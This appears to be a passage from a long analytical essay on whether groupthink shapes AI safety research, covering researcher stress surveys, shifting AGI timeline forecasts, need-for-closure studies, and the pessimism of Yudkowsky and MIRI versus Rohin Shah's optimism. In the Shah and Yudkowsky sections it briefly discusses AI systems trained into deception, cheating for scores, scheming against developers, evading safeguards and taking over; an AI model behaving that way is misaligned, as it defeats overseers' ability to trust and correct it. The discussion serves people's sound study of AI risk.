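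Early-career academics are a natural comparison because they do similar work under similar pressures, mostly without believing that the world is about to end. In *Nature*'s 2020 survey of about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving science because of mental health concerns related to their work. That is close to the 45% in Greenberg's survey, although his question also counted people who had thought about cutting back. In *Nature*'s 2019 survey of about 6,300 doctoral students, 49% said that their university had a long-hours culture, which sometimes included working through the night. This figure does not compare well with the 68% who struggled to switch off, because people can work short hours and still worry about work in the evening.

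Emily Satinsky and colleagues pooled studies of doctoral students in 2021 and estimated that 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression and 17% had clinically significant symptoms of anxiety. The 17% is not comparable to the 54% in Greenberg's survey who reported anxiety or worry, because ticking "anxiety or worry" on a list requires much less than reaching a clinical threshold on a questionnaire. A better comparison is Greenberg's finding that very few of his respondents had a disorder. On that measure the doctoral students seem to be worse off, which counts against the view that existential stakes are the main cause of distress.

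Defenders of the existential explanation can reasonably reply that academia has low pay and too few permanent jobs, while AI safety is comparatively well funded. If AI safety workers report as much strain as academics without facing those pressures themselves, something else must be causing it, and the stakes are the obvious candidate.

Funding for AI safety doesn't guarantee job security for the people who work in it. Many newcomers move between fellowships that last a few months, then apply for a grant, another fellowship or a job. MATS, a prominent training programme in AI safety, followed up 18 fellows from one cohort five months after their extended fellowships ended. A third were doing independent research, and about one in six was unemployed. Eighteen people are too few to represent the field, but most postdocs would recognise their situation.

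Some of the strain may have little to do with either explanation. Greenberg described himself as a lifelong worrier, but thought this kind of work would affect calmer people too. The pseudonymous writer of *Mental health on the (AI) periphery* (makataomu, 2026) is trying to enter AI safety from a region with few contacts in the field, and describes many years of depressive feelings, low self-esteem, and a habit of mistaking signs of illness for a lack of discipline. Ambitious fields may attract people who are hard on themselves and then reward their self-criticism.

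The headline figures from Greenberg's sample combine all cause areas, so comparing the areas separately would help. If people working on animal welfare or global health find it as hard to switch off as people working on AI, then belief in human extinction can't be necessary for this kind of strain, although a strong sense of moral duty might be. A survey that asked AI safety researchers about their p(doom), job security and stress would be even more useful.

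The dispute matters for the groupthink argument because Janis's condition requires an external threat. A researcher who is anxious because her fellowship ends in March is under stress, but not the stress that a critic infers from her p(doom). If the people who decide on her next grant favour a particular strategy, she may well keep her doubts about it to herself. She would be doing so out of a reasonable fear of losing her income, and the remedy would be longer contracts.

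### Chronic strain and decision stress

While preparing for the podcast, Rodriguez spoke to a couple of therapists who mainly treat people working on existential risks. They told her that some clients feel a kind of high when they first encounter the ideas, because they think they have learned something important and found a way to help. Later, many enter what she called a "chronic, low-grade emergency state". They check the news compulsively and feel they can't slow down. After more time in the field, some burn out or alternate between frantic work and collapse.

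Therapists see the people who seek help, so their account probably exaggerates how common this state is. It fits the survey well, though, as both point to people who can still do their jobs but rarely feel off duty.

Rodriguez and Greenberg called this state "hypervigilance", meaning constant alertness to danger rather than the panicky search that Janis and Mann described. Someone who reads every post about a new AI model may be hypervigilant in Rodriguez and Greenberg's sense without making any decision. Greenberg compared such people to a friend terrified of flying who constantly checks the weather before each trip. The friend never learns that flying is safe, only that it is safe after enough checking, so the fear persists.

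Janis studied both brief and prolonged stress, so duration alone doesn't distinguish his cases from the chronic stress of AI safety researchers. The missile crisis was over in under two weeks, but the escalation in Vietnam, which he counted as groupthink, went on for years. In all his cases, a group had to make a decision in which every option could go badly wrong. On Alexander George's reading, the stress of deciding also had to be severe. The strain in Greenberg's survey seems to be moderate for most people, and trouble switching off, guilt and imposter syndrome can all arise without any decision to make.

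Rodriguez mentioned some painful choices that people in this work face, such as whether to delay having children because the next few years might be the most important of their careers. Such choices could produce decision stress in the full Janis–Mann sense, but they are personal and don't determine which approach to alignment a research team adopts.

The evidence supports chronic strain among people who work on catastrophic risks, but offers much less support for the acute decision stress on which the groupthink argument depends. Acute stress could still occur, for instance when a company's safety team has to decide within days whether a new model is too dangerous to release. A critic would do better to study those meetings than to cite burnout figures. The survey predates the public alarm over Coxon's resignation, so the strain may have grown since.

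Chronic strain could also affect strategy by leaving researchers with less energy to compare plans, and those who swing between frantic work and exhaustion may never find a calm week to do it. According to Rodriguez, several of Greenberg's respondents reported becoming less anxious once they began concrete work on the problem, because acting was easier to bear than passive dread. This is probably good for them, and for the field if the work is useful. But a researcher who stops to ask whether her project is the right one may have to give up what keeps her calm. Janis thought that agreement soothed anxious groups in much the same way, and a researcher could get the same comfort from her project without agreeing with anyone.

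## Short timelines as time pressure

Short timelines can put researchers under time pressure only if they expect transformative AI soon and that expectation affects them roughly as a deadline affects people in an experiment. Published forecasts are strong evidence of what researchers expect. It is harder to establish whether the expectation feels like a deadline, because psychologists have mostly studied deadlines of minutes.

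### Forecasts from 2024 to late 2026

The best-documented timelines in the field are those of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, both of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which each of them gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. The last row of the table applies a later change of about a year and a half for both men, reported in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

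| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo pushed his median forecast back by about three and a half years during 2025. At first the main reason was an argument, partly Lifland's, about the size of the gap between AI systems' test scores and their ability to do real work. By November he also thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than he had expected.

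Other forecasters moved the same way. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalls that short timelines spread through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. According to Wiblin (2026), forecasts in the second half of the year became even longer than they had been before those models appeared. Ryan Greenblatt made a smaller revision. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%. His estimate fell more for the nearer date, which is the one that would make someone hurry.

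Lifland thinks he shortened his timelines in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter ones. Three years earlier, he had guarded against this influence by assuming that people in AI safety were biased towards short timelines or had entered the field because of them. Forecasts can converge in this way without anyone being under stress.

In 2026 the forecasts reversed direction and became shorter. By April, AI systems had improved at coding faster than the group expected, and Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Three months later, they revised their views sharply.

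### The November update

The cause was a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic. It estimated that the combined test score of the company's internal models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speedup.

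Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have had. This figure comes from a rate of 1.9 times normal, with AI accounting for 80% of the increase (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). In August, the probability of so large an effect by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive.

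All the authors now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

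The forecast depends heavily on METR's numbers. When METR tried other assumptions about how hard its test questions were, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would range from a factor of 1.08, which is almost nothing, to a factor of 2.5. METR acknowledged that the 80% is a guess.

Lifland and colleagues published five days after METR. They wrote that they wanted to publish quickly because the topic was urgent, and admitted that their modelling might contain errors, so a belief that time was short did affect how they worked. But they also did much of what Janis and Mann expected of careful decision makers. They tried several methods, which gave median dates between February 2027 and mid-2028, looked for reasons why their earlier model had failed, and asked readers to correct them. They had thought the result less than 4% likely, so a large change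 in their views was probably justified.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still expects a much longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo thinks that once AI systems can do AI research, they will probably improve themselves very quickly, even without much more computing power or data. Erdil doubts that the evidence for this is strong enough. He sees around a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

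Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who hosted their discussion, expected a debate but found that they agreed on more than he had thought. Both considered the difference between 20% and over 50% fairly small, given what is at stake. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, as he says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

By late 2026, many prominent forecasters believed that time was short, and even Erdil took the possibility seriously. But people in the field don't all feel the same deadline. Starting a ten-year research programme makes sense for someone with a median of 2040, but not for someone who expects AI to overtake human researchers next year.

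### Need for closure

Psychologists usually explain how time pressure affects judgement through the need for closure, the wish for any definite answer over continued uncertainty. Arie Kruglanski, who developed the idea, treats it as both a personality trait and a state that situations can cause. He and Donna Webster proposed that people first "seize" on an early answer that seems likely to end the uncertainty, then "freeze" on it, so that later information has little effect.

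A research team with a high need for closure might adopt the first workable proposal and then treat every objection as an attempt to reopen a settled question. Hypervigilance in the Janis–Mann model also begins with a hurried choice, but a panicking team may abandon its plan as quickly as it adopted it. If time pressure works through need for closure, the team is likely to stick with its plan. This persistence is closer to what critics of AI safety mean when they say the field settled on a strategy too early.

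In *Motivated cognition and group interaction*, De Grada, Kruglanski and colleagues (1999) tested the idea on groups of four undergraduates. Each group played a company committee that had to divide a sum of money among deserving employees. Independent observers coded videotapes of the whole discussion.

In one study, researchers measured students' need for closure as a trait and also raised it by putting them under time pressure. Students who were high in the trait or under time pressure spent more of the discussion on the task and less on what the coding scheme calls positive social-emotional acts, such as friendliness, joking and voicing agreement. In another study, they found that groups whose members were high in the trait put more pressure on members to conform, and had less equal participation, than groups whose members were low in it.

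De Grada and colleagues found the pressure to conform when they compared personalities, in a study that didn't vary time pressure. These results therefore don't show that deadlines make groups conform. When the researchers did vary time pressure, students in a hurry became more businesslike, which fits poorly with Janis's account of warm, loyal groups. The students may still have reached agreement faster, but friendly feeling is unlikely to be the reason.

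*Groups as epistemic providers* (2006), a later review of laboratory and field research by Kruglanski and his colleagues, argues more broadly that a high need for closure leads to pressure for uniform opinions, rejection of dissenters, support for autocratic leaders and resistance to change. The review predicts these effects whether the need comes from the members' personalities or from their situation. If it is right, a deadline could make a group conform. But a critic of AI safety who cites the review would have to rely on the studies in which the situation raised the need for closure, because nobody has shown that AI safety researchers have an unusually high need for closure as a trait. Their habit of assigning probabilities might even suggest a low one.

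Antonio Chirumbolo and colleagues, in *Effects of Need for Closure on Creativity in Small Group Interactions* (2004), found that time pressure also reduced group members' creative contributions to a discussion. This is perhaps the most worrying result for AI safety, which may still need new ideas. But a group with only a few minutes has good reason to leave out its stranger suggestions, so the result doesn't by itself show that hurried groups judge badly.

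More recent experiments on individuals suggest that time pressure may harden disagreement. Esade's *Why debates on divisive issues get stuck* describes five studies by Namrata Goyal, Krishna Savani and Michael Morris on people's willingness to compromise over issues such as abortion and hunting. In one, time pressure increased people's need for closure and made them more likely to reject middle-ground positions. People on both sides of the abortion debate became less flexible.

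The participants seem to have frozen on the opposing views they already held. If AI safety researchers react the same way, short timelines would make a team that already agrees less likely to change its mind. Short timelines would also make it harder for rival camps to learn from each other, such as those who want to pause AI development and those who want to make it safer from inside the companies. An outsider would see confident disagreement across the field and might wrongly conclude that it had no problem with closure.

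### When hurried methods work better

Janis and Mann thought hypervigilance was a bad way to make decisions. Joan Johnston, James Driskell and Eduardo Salas tested this in *Vigilant and Hypervigilant Decision Making* (*Journal of Applied Psychology*, 1997). They taught some participants to search systematically, consider all the options and review the information before deciding. They taught others a hypervigilant procedure, which was to search selectively, consider few options and decide quickly without reviewing the evidence. The hypervigilant group did better on a realistic simulated naval task under time pressure.

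They argued that the careful procedure suits problems where people have the time and information to compare every option. In many real tasks, information keeps arriving and a late answer is of little use, so a quick, selective search works better.

The experiment separates hurried decision-making from panic, which Janis and Mann had put under one name. Participants followed a hurried procedure because a trainer had taught it to them, and they may not have been panicking. The result therefore gives no reason to think that panic helps, but it does mean that a short search for alternatives doesn't prove a decision was bad. A company's safety team with three days to respond to a dangerous fault in a released model might do well to act on the first adequate fix.

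Choosing a research strategy differs from making decisions on a simulated ship, where people face many similar cases and the right answers exist whether or not anyone finds them in time. Nobody has aligned a superhuman AI before, so researchers can't rely on practised judgement about which approach works, and they may not learn for years whether they chose well. Quick methods of deciding are least reliable under these conditions. It may still be rational to commit early, depending on what researchers would lose by searching longer.

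### From minutes to years

Laboratory experiments on time pressure limit how long people have to make a decision. A timeline is a forecast of when an event will happen, and even a short one may leave enough time to decide.

Short timelines immediately rule out options that take too long. Suppose a student in December 2026 is choosing between a five-year doctorate and a six-month fellowship in AI safety. If Kokotajlo is right, AI will probably overtake human researchers about four years before she finishes the doctorate. If Erdil's median is right, she will have eight or nine years left to use it. Her choice depends heavily on which forecast she believes, but she doesn't have to decide this week under either one. She may feel rushed because applications close on Friday, but that deadline doesn't depend on AI timelines.

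The distinction is harder to maintain as the expected date gets closer. If a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in December 2027, a twelve-month project has to begin by December 2026 to finish before then. Someone who accepted the November update therefore had only a few weeks to choose such a project, though a year earlier they might have thought they had plenty of time. The experiments on deadlines probably apply better to AI safety researchers in late 2026 than they did in 2025, at least to those with the shortest timelines.

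A timeline can also change, whereas an experimenter's deadline is usually fixed. Someone who planned around Kokotajlo's median in January 2025 would have seen it move about three and a half years later by the following January, then most of the way back by November. Each change gives people a reason to reconsider, which should work against freezing, but repeatedly reconsidering may also wear them out. Careers change more slowly than forecasts, so a researcher who turned down a doctorate because of a 2027 median could not simply take it up when the median moved to 2030.

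The forecasters themselves don't seem to have frozen on their earlier estimates. Kokotajlo and Lifland publicly lengthened their timelines, then shortened them when the evidence changed. If they had needed a definite answer badly enough, they could have explained away the slow progress of 2025, especially Kokotajlo, whose reputation was tied to 2027. But people who publish probabilities every few months have unusually strong reasons to keep revising them. A forecast is also easier to give up than a research programme, so a researcher could revise her timelines every quarter without reconsidering her strategy.

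No experiment has kept groups under a deadline for years, so nobody knows whether the effects of time pressure would fade, build up or change in some other way. The laboratory evidence applies best to short, concrete episodes, such as the week before a grant deadline or a model's release. It gives much less support to the idea that a whole field has been rushed into a strategy over several years.

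### The argument over chilling out in 2028

In June 2025, Valentine, a long-standing member of the online forum LessWrong, where people have discussed AI risk for many years, published *Consider chilling out in 2028*. It suggested that the community should seriously reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in 2028 felt much as it did in 2025. Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell if a price falls too far. Deciding in advance what would change your mind is also good practice by Janis and Mann's standards.

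Valentine suspected that AGI would always seem imminent, and argued that the community had spent two decades trying to frighten people into action. Frightening people might make sense in a burning house, which everyone has to leave at once, but if the house is sinking slowly into quicksand, years of fear will leave them exhausted and in the same danger. Valentine also guessed that some of the fear came from emotional distress in early life rather than from AI, and conceded that this would be hard to disprove. Some readers replied that the guess didn't match their own experience.

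Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the date because most people he knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so they would learn little from an uneventful 2028. Valentine hadn't known this, and replied that almost everyone seemed to be worrying about AGI arriving in the next few years. If someone in the community since 2011 could get that impression, newcomers and journalists presumably could too.

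Part of the confusion came from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the detailed scenario that made Kokotajlo's group famous, in which AI overtakes human abilities in 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians were later. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the chances don't add up to half until 2029. The AI Futures Project later complained that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with its new median, which exaggerated how much its forecast had changed.

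Habryka agreed that very short timelines got more than their share of attention, but thought there was a decent reason for it, since governments would need to act now only if AGI were close. Another commenter replied that this didn't seem to be the real reason short timelines spread more easily than long ones, and that the resulting bias was unlikely to match the extra attention they deserve. The commenter advised fully correcting for the bias before deciding how much extra weight to give short timelines.

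This is a more plausible way for short timelines to create time pressure than the one Valentine proposed, because it doesn't require anyone to be irrational. Even if careful forecasters hold a wide range of views, the people around them could mostly hear the shortest timelines and feel more hurried than the average forecast warrants. But a forecast can spread for reasons unrelated to its accuracy and still be right. Timelines lengthened in 2025, much as Valentine had predicted, but in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's figures that AI's speedup of research was about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

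Valentine also asked whether the scenario reflected a real belief in so short a timeline or was meant to scare people. Kokotajlo replied that he had believed it. He now gave even odds by the end of 2028, and his timelines had lengthened by about a year. He added that it was "really nice, psychologically, to have timelines that are lengthening again", which had not been the case between 2020 and 2024. According to 凤凰网, when he shared the new forecast in November 2026, he said he felt fear, sadness and anger.

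The two remarks are good evidence that timelines affect how at least one leading forecaster feels. They are weaker evidence of time pressure, because a shorter timeline also brings the danger closer, which could explain the feelings by itself. A patient who learns they have half as long to live as they thought will be frightened and sad, but that has little to do with how long they have to choose a treatment.

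Others in the discussion said timelines hardly affected them. One had been working about as hard as he knew how since 2015, and thought he would do much the same if his timelines shortened by five years or lengthened by fifteen. He attributed his periods of depression or burnout mainly to his surroundings and his own mistakes. Another commenter had chosen to take things easier because of burnout, and thought people should relax more now and sprint as the end got near. Sprinting now and relaxing in 2028 seemed to this commenter "exactly the wrong policy". These views were all volunteered on a forum, so they show that reactions differ but not which reaction is typical.

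Habryka also connected short timelines with loss of hope. He thought timelines of less than five years would be "really very hard", though still worth trying to survive, and saw lots of hope in timelines of five to fifteen years. For him, a shorter timeline lowers the chance that any plan will work. A critic could argue that short timelines therefore do harm by making researchers pessimistic, even if they leave enough time to think. But Janis's condition is about hope of finding a better plan than the favoured one. A researcher could keep that hope while losing confidence in the favoured plan because it needs fifteen years.

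## Pessimism about alignment and hope for a better plan

Janis's condition is about hope of finding a better plan, which a researcher can have or lack whether they are pessimistic or quite optimistic about alignment.

### Two researchers

Suppose Marta and Tomas work at the same AI company, which plans to use today's AI systems to help align their successors. Marta gives this plan a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe. She expects any other plan to fail too, but thinks a few months of searching might find one with an 8% chance. So she keeps reading and asks the plan's critics what they would do instead. Tomas gives the company's plan a 90% chance. He doubts that anyone will improve on it and has stopped looking.

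Marta sounds more desperate, but Tomas is the one with low hope in Janis's sense. He could also be under severe stress, since he still sees a 10% chance of catastrophe. His confidence limits his hope, because no alternative could beat a plan he gives a 90% chance of success by more than ten percentage points. He may be right to stop looking for a better one.

In practice, people who lose hope in one plan probably tend to lose hope of finding a better one too. Someone who has watched ten plans fail has some reason to expect the eleventh to fail. If Marta decided that every plan had the same negligible chance of working, she would also lose hope of finding a better one. But she would have no particular reason to defend the company's plan, so a critic would still have to explain why her despair made her agree with it.

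### Yudkowsky's case against the technical plans

The best-known pessimist is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. He was writing about AI as a threat to human survival long before most researchers took the idea seriously. On 1 April 2022 he announced on LessWrong that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and that doubling its chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%". Yudkowsky endorsed a clarification that the title was a joke, since expecting doom isn't a strategy.

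His serious proposal was a way of comparing plans that will almost certainly fail. He measured dignity in the log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Going from 0.01% to 0.02% adds about one bit, while going from 50% to 51% adds only about 0.06. From a given starting point, log odds rank plans in the same order as ordinary probabilities. But small improvements no longer look negligible on the log scale, so a person with almost no hope of success still has a reason to look for a better plan.

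Yudkowsky set out his technical reasons two months later in *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI also published. He argued that developers can safely train and test an AI system only while it is too weak to kill everyone. Its alignment then has to carry over to a far more capable system, in situations the training never covered, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to try again. Looking inside the system might reveal that it was planning to kill people, but wouldn't show its developers how to build one that wasn't. A careful company can't escape the problem by holding back, because others will be able to build something just as dangerous within a couple of years.

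He didn't think alignment was impossible. If researchers had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he thought, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. So he believed a better plan existed but doubted anyone would find it in time. He had little faith in the field's ability to search for it, because he thought the field attracted people who chose problems they could publish on and had no way of recognising real progress.

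Yudkowsky also advised discounting new ideas heavily. He wrote that in such an unfamiliar field, a scheme that seems to have a 40% chance of working has a 0% chance in real life. People who apply this rule to every plan simply become more pessimistic, but if they exempt their own plan, they will never find a better one.

In 2022, though, Yudkowsky was rejecting the field's solutions without offering his own, so he had no favoured plan for the rule to protect. It is hard to see whose plan his followers could have been supporting.

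### MIRI's campaign for a halt

By 2023, MIRI had a favoured plan. In a 2024 strategy update, it wrote of a "glimmer of hope" and said it would probably put policy and communications ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky had dismissed a similar idea in *AGI Ruin*. He wrote that if the leading companies and governments all held back, they would only delay the danger, unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide, which MIRI was now trying to bring about.

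In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) explained that MIRI hoped to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development and believed that "nothing less than this" would save humanity. This belief is the closest any of these pessimists comes to Janis's condition. Taken literally, it rules out weaker measures but not different ones that might work as well. Even so, a MIRI employee with a promising technical idea would have to argue against the organisation's published belief.

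Yet the plan allows for the possibility that somebody may find a better one later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft of the kind of treaty MIRI wants, which would hold back superintelligence only until it could be developed safely. If Yudkowsky is right that a century of retries would be enough to solve alignment, a halt is meant to provide the time.

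MIRI's pessimism also led it to give up the technical research it had pursued for years and look for something else, which is the opposite of what the groupthink argument predicts. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, prospective donors were told that MIRI intended to try things unlike any it had tried before, so its past work would be a poor guide to its future projects.

MIRI's goal has stayed the same since 2023. In October 2026 it updated a memo of statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures that suggest China is willing to engage on AI governance. Three years is a short time to work toward an arms-control treaty, so persistence alone doesn't show that MIRI is closed-minded. But a collection of encouraging statements is more useful for persuading others than for testing the plan. To test it, MIRI would also have to collect evidence that China would refuse, and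 decide how much would show that a halt is unrealistic.

### Shah's reasons for hope

Rohin Shah leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind. Wiblin interviewed him in December 2025 for 80,000 Hours, which published the interview in June 2026. Wiblin presented Shah as a dissenter in a field where most people think AI systems will probably end up with catastrophically wrong goals unless a massive effort prevents it.

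Shah finds catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to have built his career around it, but no argument has convinced him that it would happen by default. One common worry is that developers will accidentally train AI systems to deceive them, and Shah agrees that this could easily happen. But he thought developers would train systems on tasks lasting a week or a month at most, so he would expect a deceptive system to learn to cheat for a good score at the end of the task. Taking over the world would make sense only for a system with much longer-term goals. He concedes that a habit of deception might spread from short tasks to long ones, and his argument gets weaker as the training tasks get longer.

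Examples of AI systems scheming against their developers haven't changed his mind. He thinks that in some the system is playing an incompetent science fiction villain, and in others it is arguably protecting good values. He also takes little comfort from the good behaviour of current systems, because his original worry was about future systems whose reasoning humans can't follow.

Rohin Shah's sharpest disagreement with Yudkowsky is over how much researchers can learn from weaker systems. Yudkowsky expects many of the worst problems to appear only once a system is already dangerous, while Shah expects to see many of them earlier and have time to work on them. Shah's team usually plans between three months and five years ahead, and he thinks it would be "sheer hubris" to claim to have foreseen every problem that superintelligence will bring. If the team were unprepared for what was coming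 next, it might recommend slowing down or pausing. In a LessWrong thread, *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, one reader took this to mean that he would support a pause once danger looked imminent.

The approach works only if there is enough time between noticing a problem and having to solve it. Almost a year after Shah spoke, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up AI research much faster than they had expected, which would shorten that time.

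Like Tomas, Shah is hopeful about alignment, but he still expects better plans. He recalls that a few years ago, people liked the idea of adding alignment research to AI training data so that the systems could help with it. Opinion has since shifted towards filtering it out, partly because it might teach a misaligned system how to evade safeguards. Shah cites this reversal as a reason for companies not to bind themselves to particular safety measures. But both ideas belong to the same broad approach of fixing problems with ordinary methods as they appear, and he seems less inclined to reconsider that approach.

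Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the new research organisation Resolution, falls between Shah and Yudkowsky in his pessimism about alignment. He thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to Tom Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview with him for 80,000 Hours. Irving thinks the companies' alignment plans might work, but he sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman. He also talked about neglected research bets, which suggests he has not given up on finding a better plan.

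Shah quantified his optimism in 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. The pessimists' latest statement that gives any idea of probability comes from MIRI (2026).

| Date | Who | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Shah | About 90% that AI won't cause human extinction by acting against humans, even if people focused on the long-term future do nothing more |
| April 2022 | Yudkowsky | A chance of survival that rounds to 0% |
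| December 2025 | Shah | AI "probably" won't take over |
| May 2026 | MIRI | Catastrophe is "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods |
| June 2026 | Irving | The companies' plans "might work" |

These statements are hard to compare. Shah called his 90% extremely rough and gave it before adjusting for other researchers' views. MIRI's wording is milder than Yudkowsky's 0%, but "most likely" could mean 51% or 99%, and an organisation addressing the public may choose its words differently from someone writing to his own community. More importantly for the groupthink argument, none of the statements includes a probability that someone will find a better plan.

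### Where pessimism leads

Some pessimists give up. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds*, a summary of Yudkowsky's essay, describes people who see no decent chance of saving humanity, so they stay in bed all day or spend a tech salary on short-term pleasures instead of doing whatever gives humanity the best odds. Yudkowsky had worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%. By 2022 he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard.

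A 2026 LessWrong post calling for more psychological help for AI safety workers describes defeatism as no less widespread than stress. Its author also complains about people who carry on as if nothing unusual were happening. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the author noticed people starting to say that "we are in the endgame". This was still rare, but the author expected the mood to become general as worse incidents followed. These are one person's impressions. The author admits to having run no study, and someone campaigning for psychological support is likely to notice distress.

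Defeatism fits Janis's theory poorly. A researcher who has stopped trying has no plan to protect and doesn't need anyone to agree with her. Her state is closer to the kind of defensive avoidance in which people put off a decision. She could still make groupthink worse. Because she no longer sees the point of making the effort to object, she might go along with whatever her team leader proposes, and her silence would look like support to an outsider.

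Other pessimists may be tempted to gamble. The 2026 post said the situation called for desperate measures, but expressed fear that some of them would do enough damage to cancel out everything else. In 2022, Yudkowsky similarly warned about people who assume their scheme will work because otherwise everyone dies anyway, and who then respond to the next piece of bad news with another such assumption. Someone who makes three of these assumptions, each with an independent 10% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a one in a thousand chance of being the real one.

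A group could unite behind a gamble and use "we're dead otherwise" as an excuse not to examine the risks, which would be a pessimistic form of groupthink. But an extreme proposal isn't always reckless. In *Pausing AI developments isn’t enough*, a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for governments to be willing to launch military strikes on rogue data centres. In a forum discussion of the article, one supporter thought that treaties might need that kind of force behind them, but added that this didn't justify other ideas that merely sounded as extreme.

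Pessimism can also lead people to look for a different strategy, as it did with MIRI. One LessWrong commenter doubts that even a hundred years of work would solve the technical problems, and so now considers making humans more intelligent much more important than before. Another replied that smarter humans might speed up AI development more than alignment.

Some readers also openly disagreed with Yudkowsky's essay, including people willing to grant his premises. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed, but still found the idea of dying with dignity demotivating. The title refers to a card player's outs, the cards that could still win a losing hand. Another reader replied with an obscenity and said making dignity the goal amounted to giving up.

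The essay got a lot of upvotes, but not all of them came from people who agreed with it. When a puzzled reader asked people why they had upvoted it, some said they agreed with Yudkowsky. One put the chance of success at about 30% but wanted people to share their beliefs openly, and another wished they could give him a hug.

People who argue like this in public are not behaving like Kennedy's advisers. But most of them were arguing about which attitude to take towards doom, and they risked little by disagreeing with a man who didn't employ them. If researchers criticised their own employer's strategy just as freely, that would be stronger evidence against groupthink.

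### Stand-ins for the leader

AI safety has no single leader for researchers to agree with, but a prominent writer, a large company or a funder could fill the role for some of them.

An anonymous survey could test whether researchers treat such a person's or organisation's plan as the best obtainable. Researchers would estimate how likely the plan is to work and how likely another year of searching is to produce a better one. Marta would give a low answer to the first question and a higher one to the second, and Tomas would do the reverse. The poll at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security included neither question. Researchers who saw little chance of finding a better plan should also say which alternatives they had examined, since a low answer after a thorough search is no sign of groupthink.

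Among writers, Yudkowsky is the obvious person to defer to, and some of his readers do. One responded to the 2022 essay by saying they would expect whatever future he and MIRI thought most likely, because MIRI's reasoning seemed so good. Another would gladly have worked on any idea that could satisfy an imaginary Yudkowsky, but had none, and so was only cultivating a garden. This second kind of deference may do more harm, because people reject their own ideas before anyone else can see them.

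But Yudkowsky may influence how people see the danger without influencing what they do about it. One of his colleagues remarked in 2022 that most full-time alignment researchers had a far lower p(doom) than he did. MIRI's change of strategy is a natural test of his influence. If many alignment researchers began campaigning for a halt as soon as MIRI did, and could give no reason except MIRI's decision, they were probably treating its plan as the best available. If most of them continued their research, Yudkowsky was not leading them in the sense that Janis's theory requires.

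An AI company has an actual leader. Shah's team can only advise, and if Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, disagrees with its recommendation, Pichai's decision stands. Shah doesn't think his team needs a veto, because he sees its job as giving decision makers the right information. That is a reasonable way to run a company, but it puts the team in much the same position as Kennedy's advisers. To find out whether team members think the company's plan is the best obtainable, one could ask them what result would make them recommend dropping it, and whether they have ever argued for an alternative their managers didn't want.

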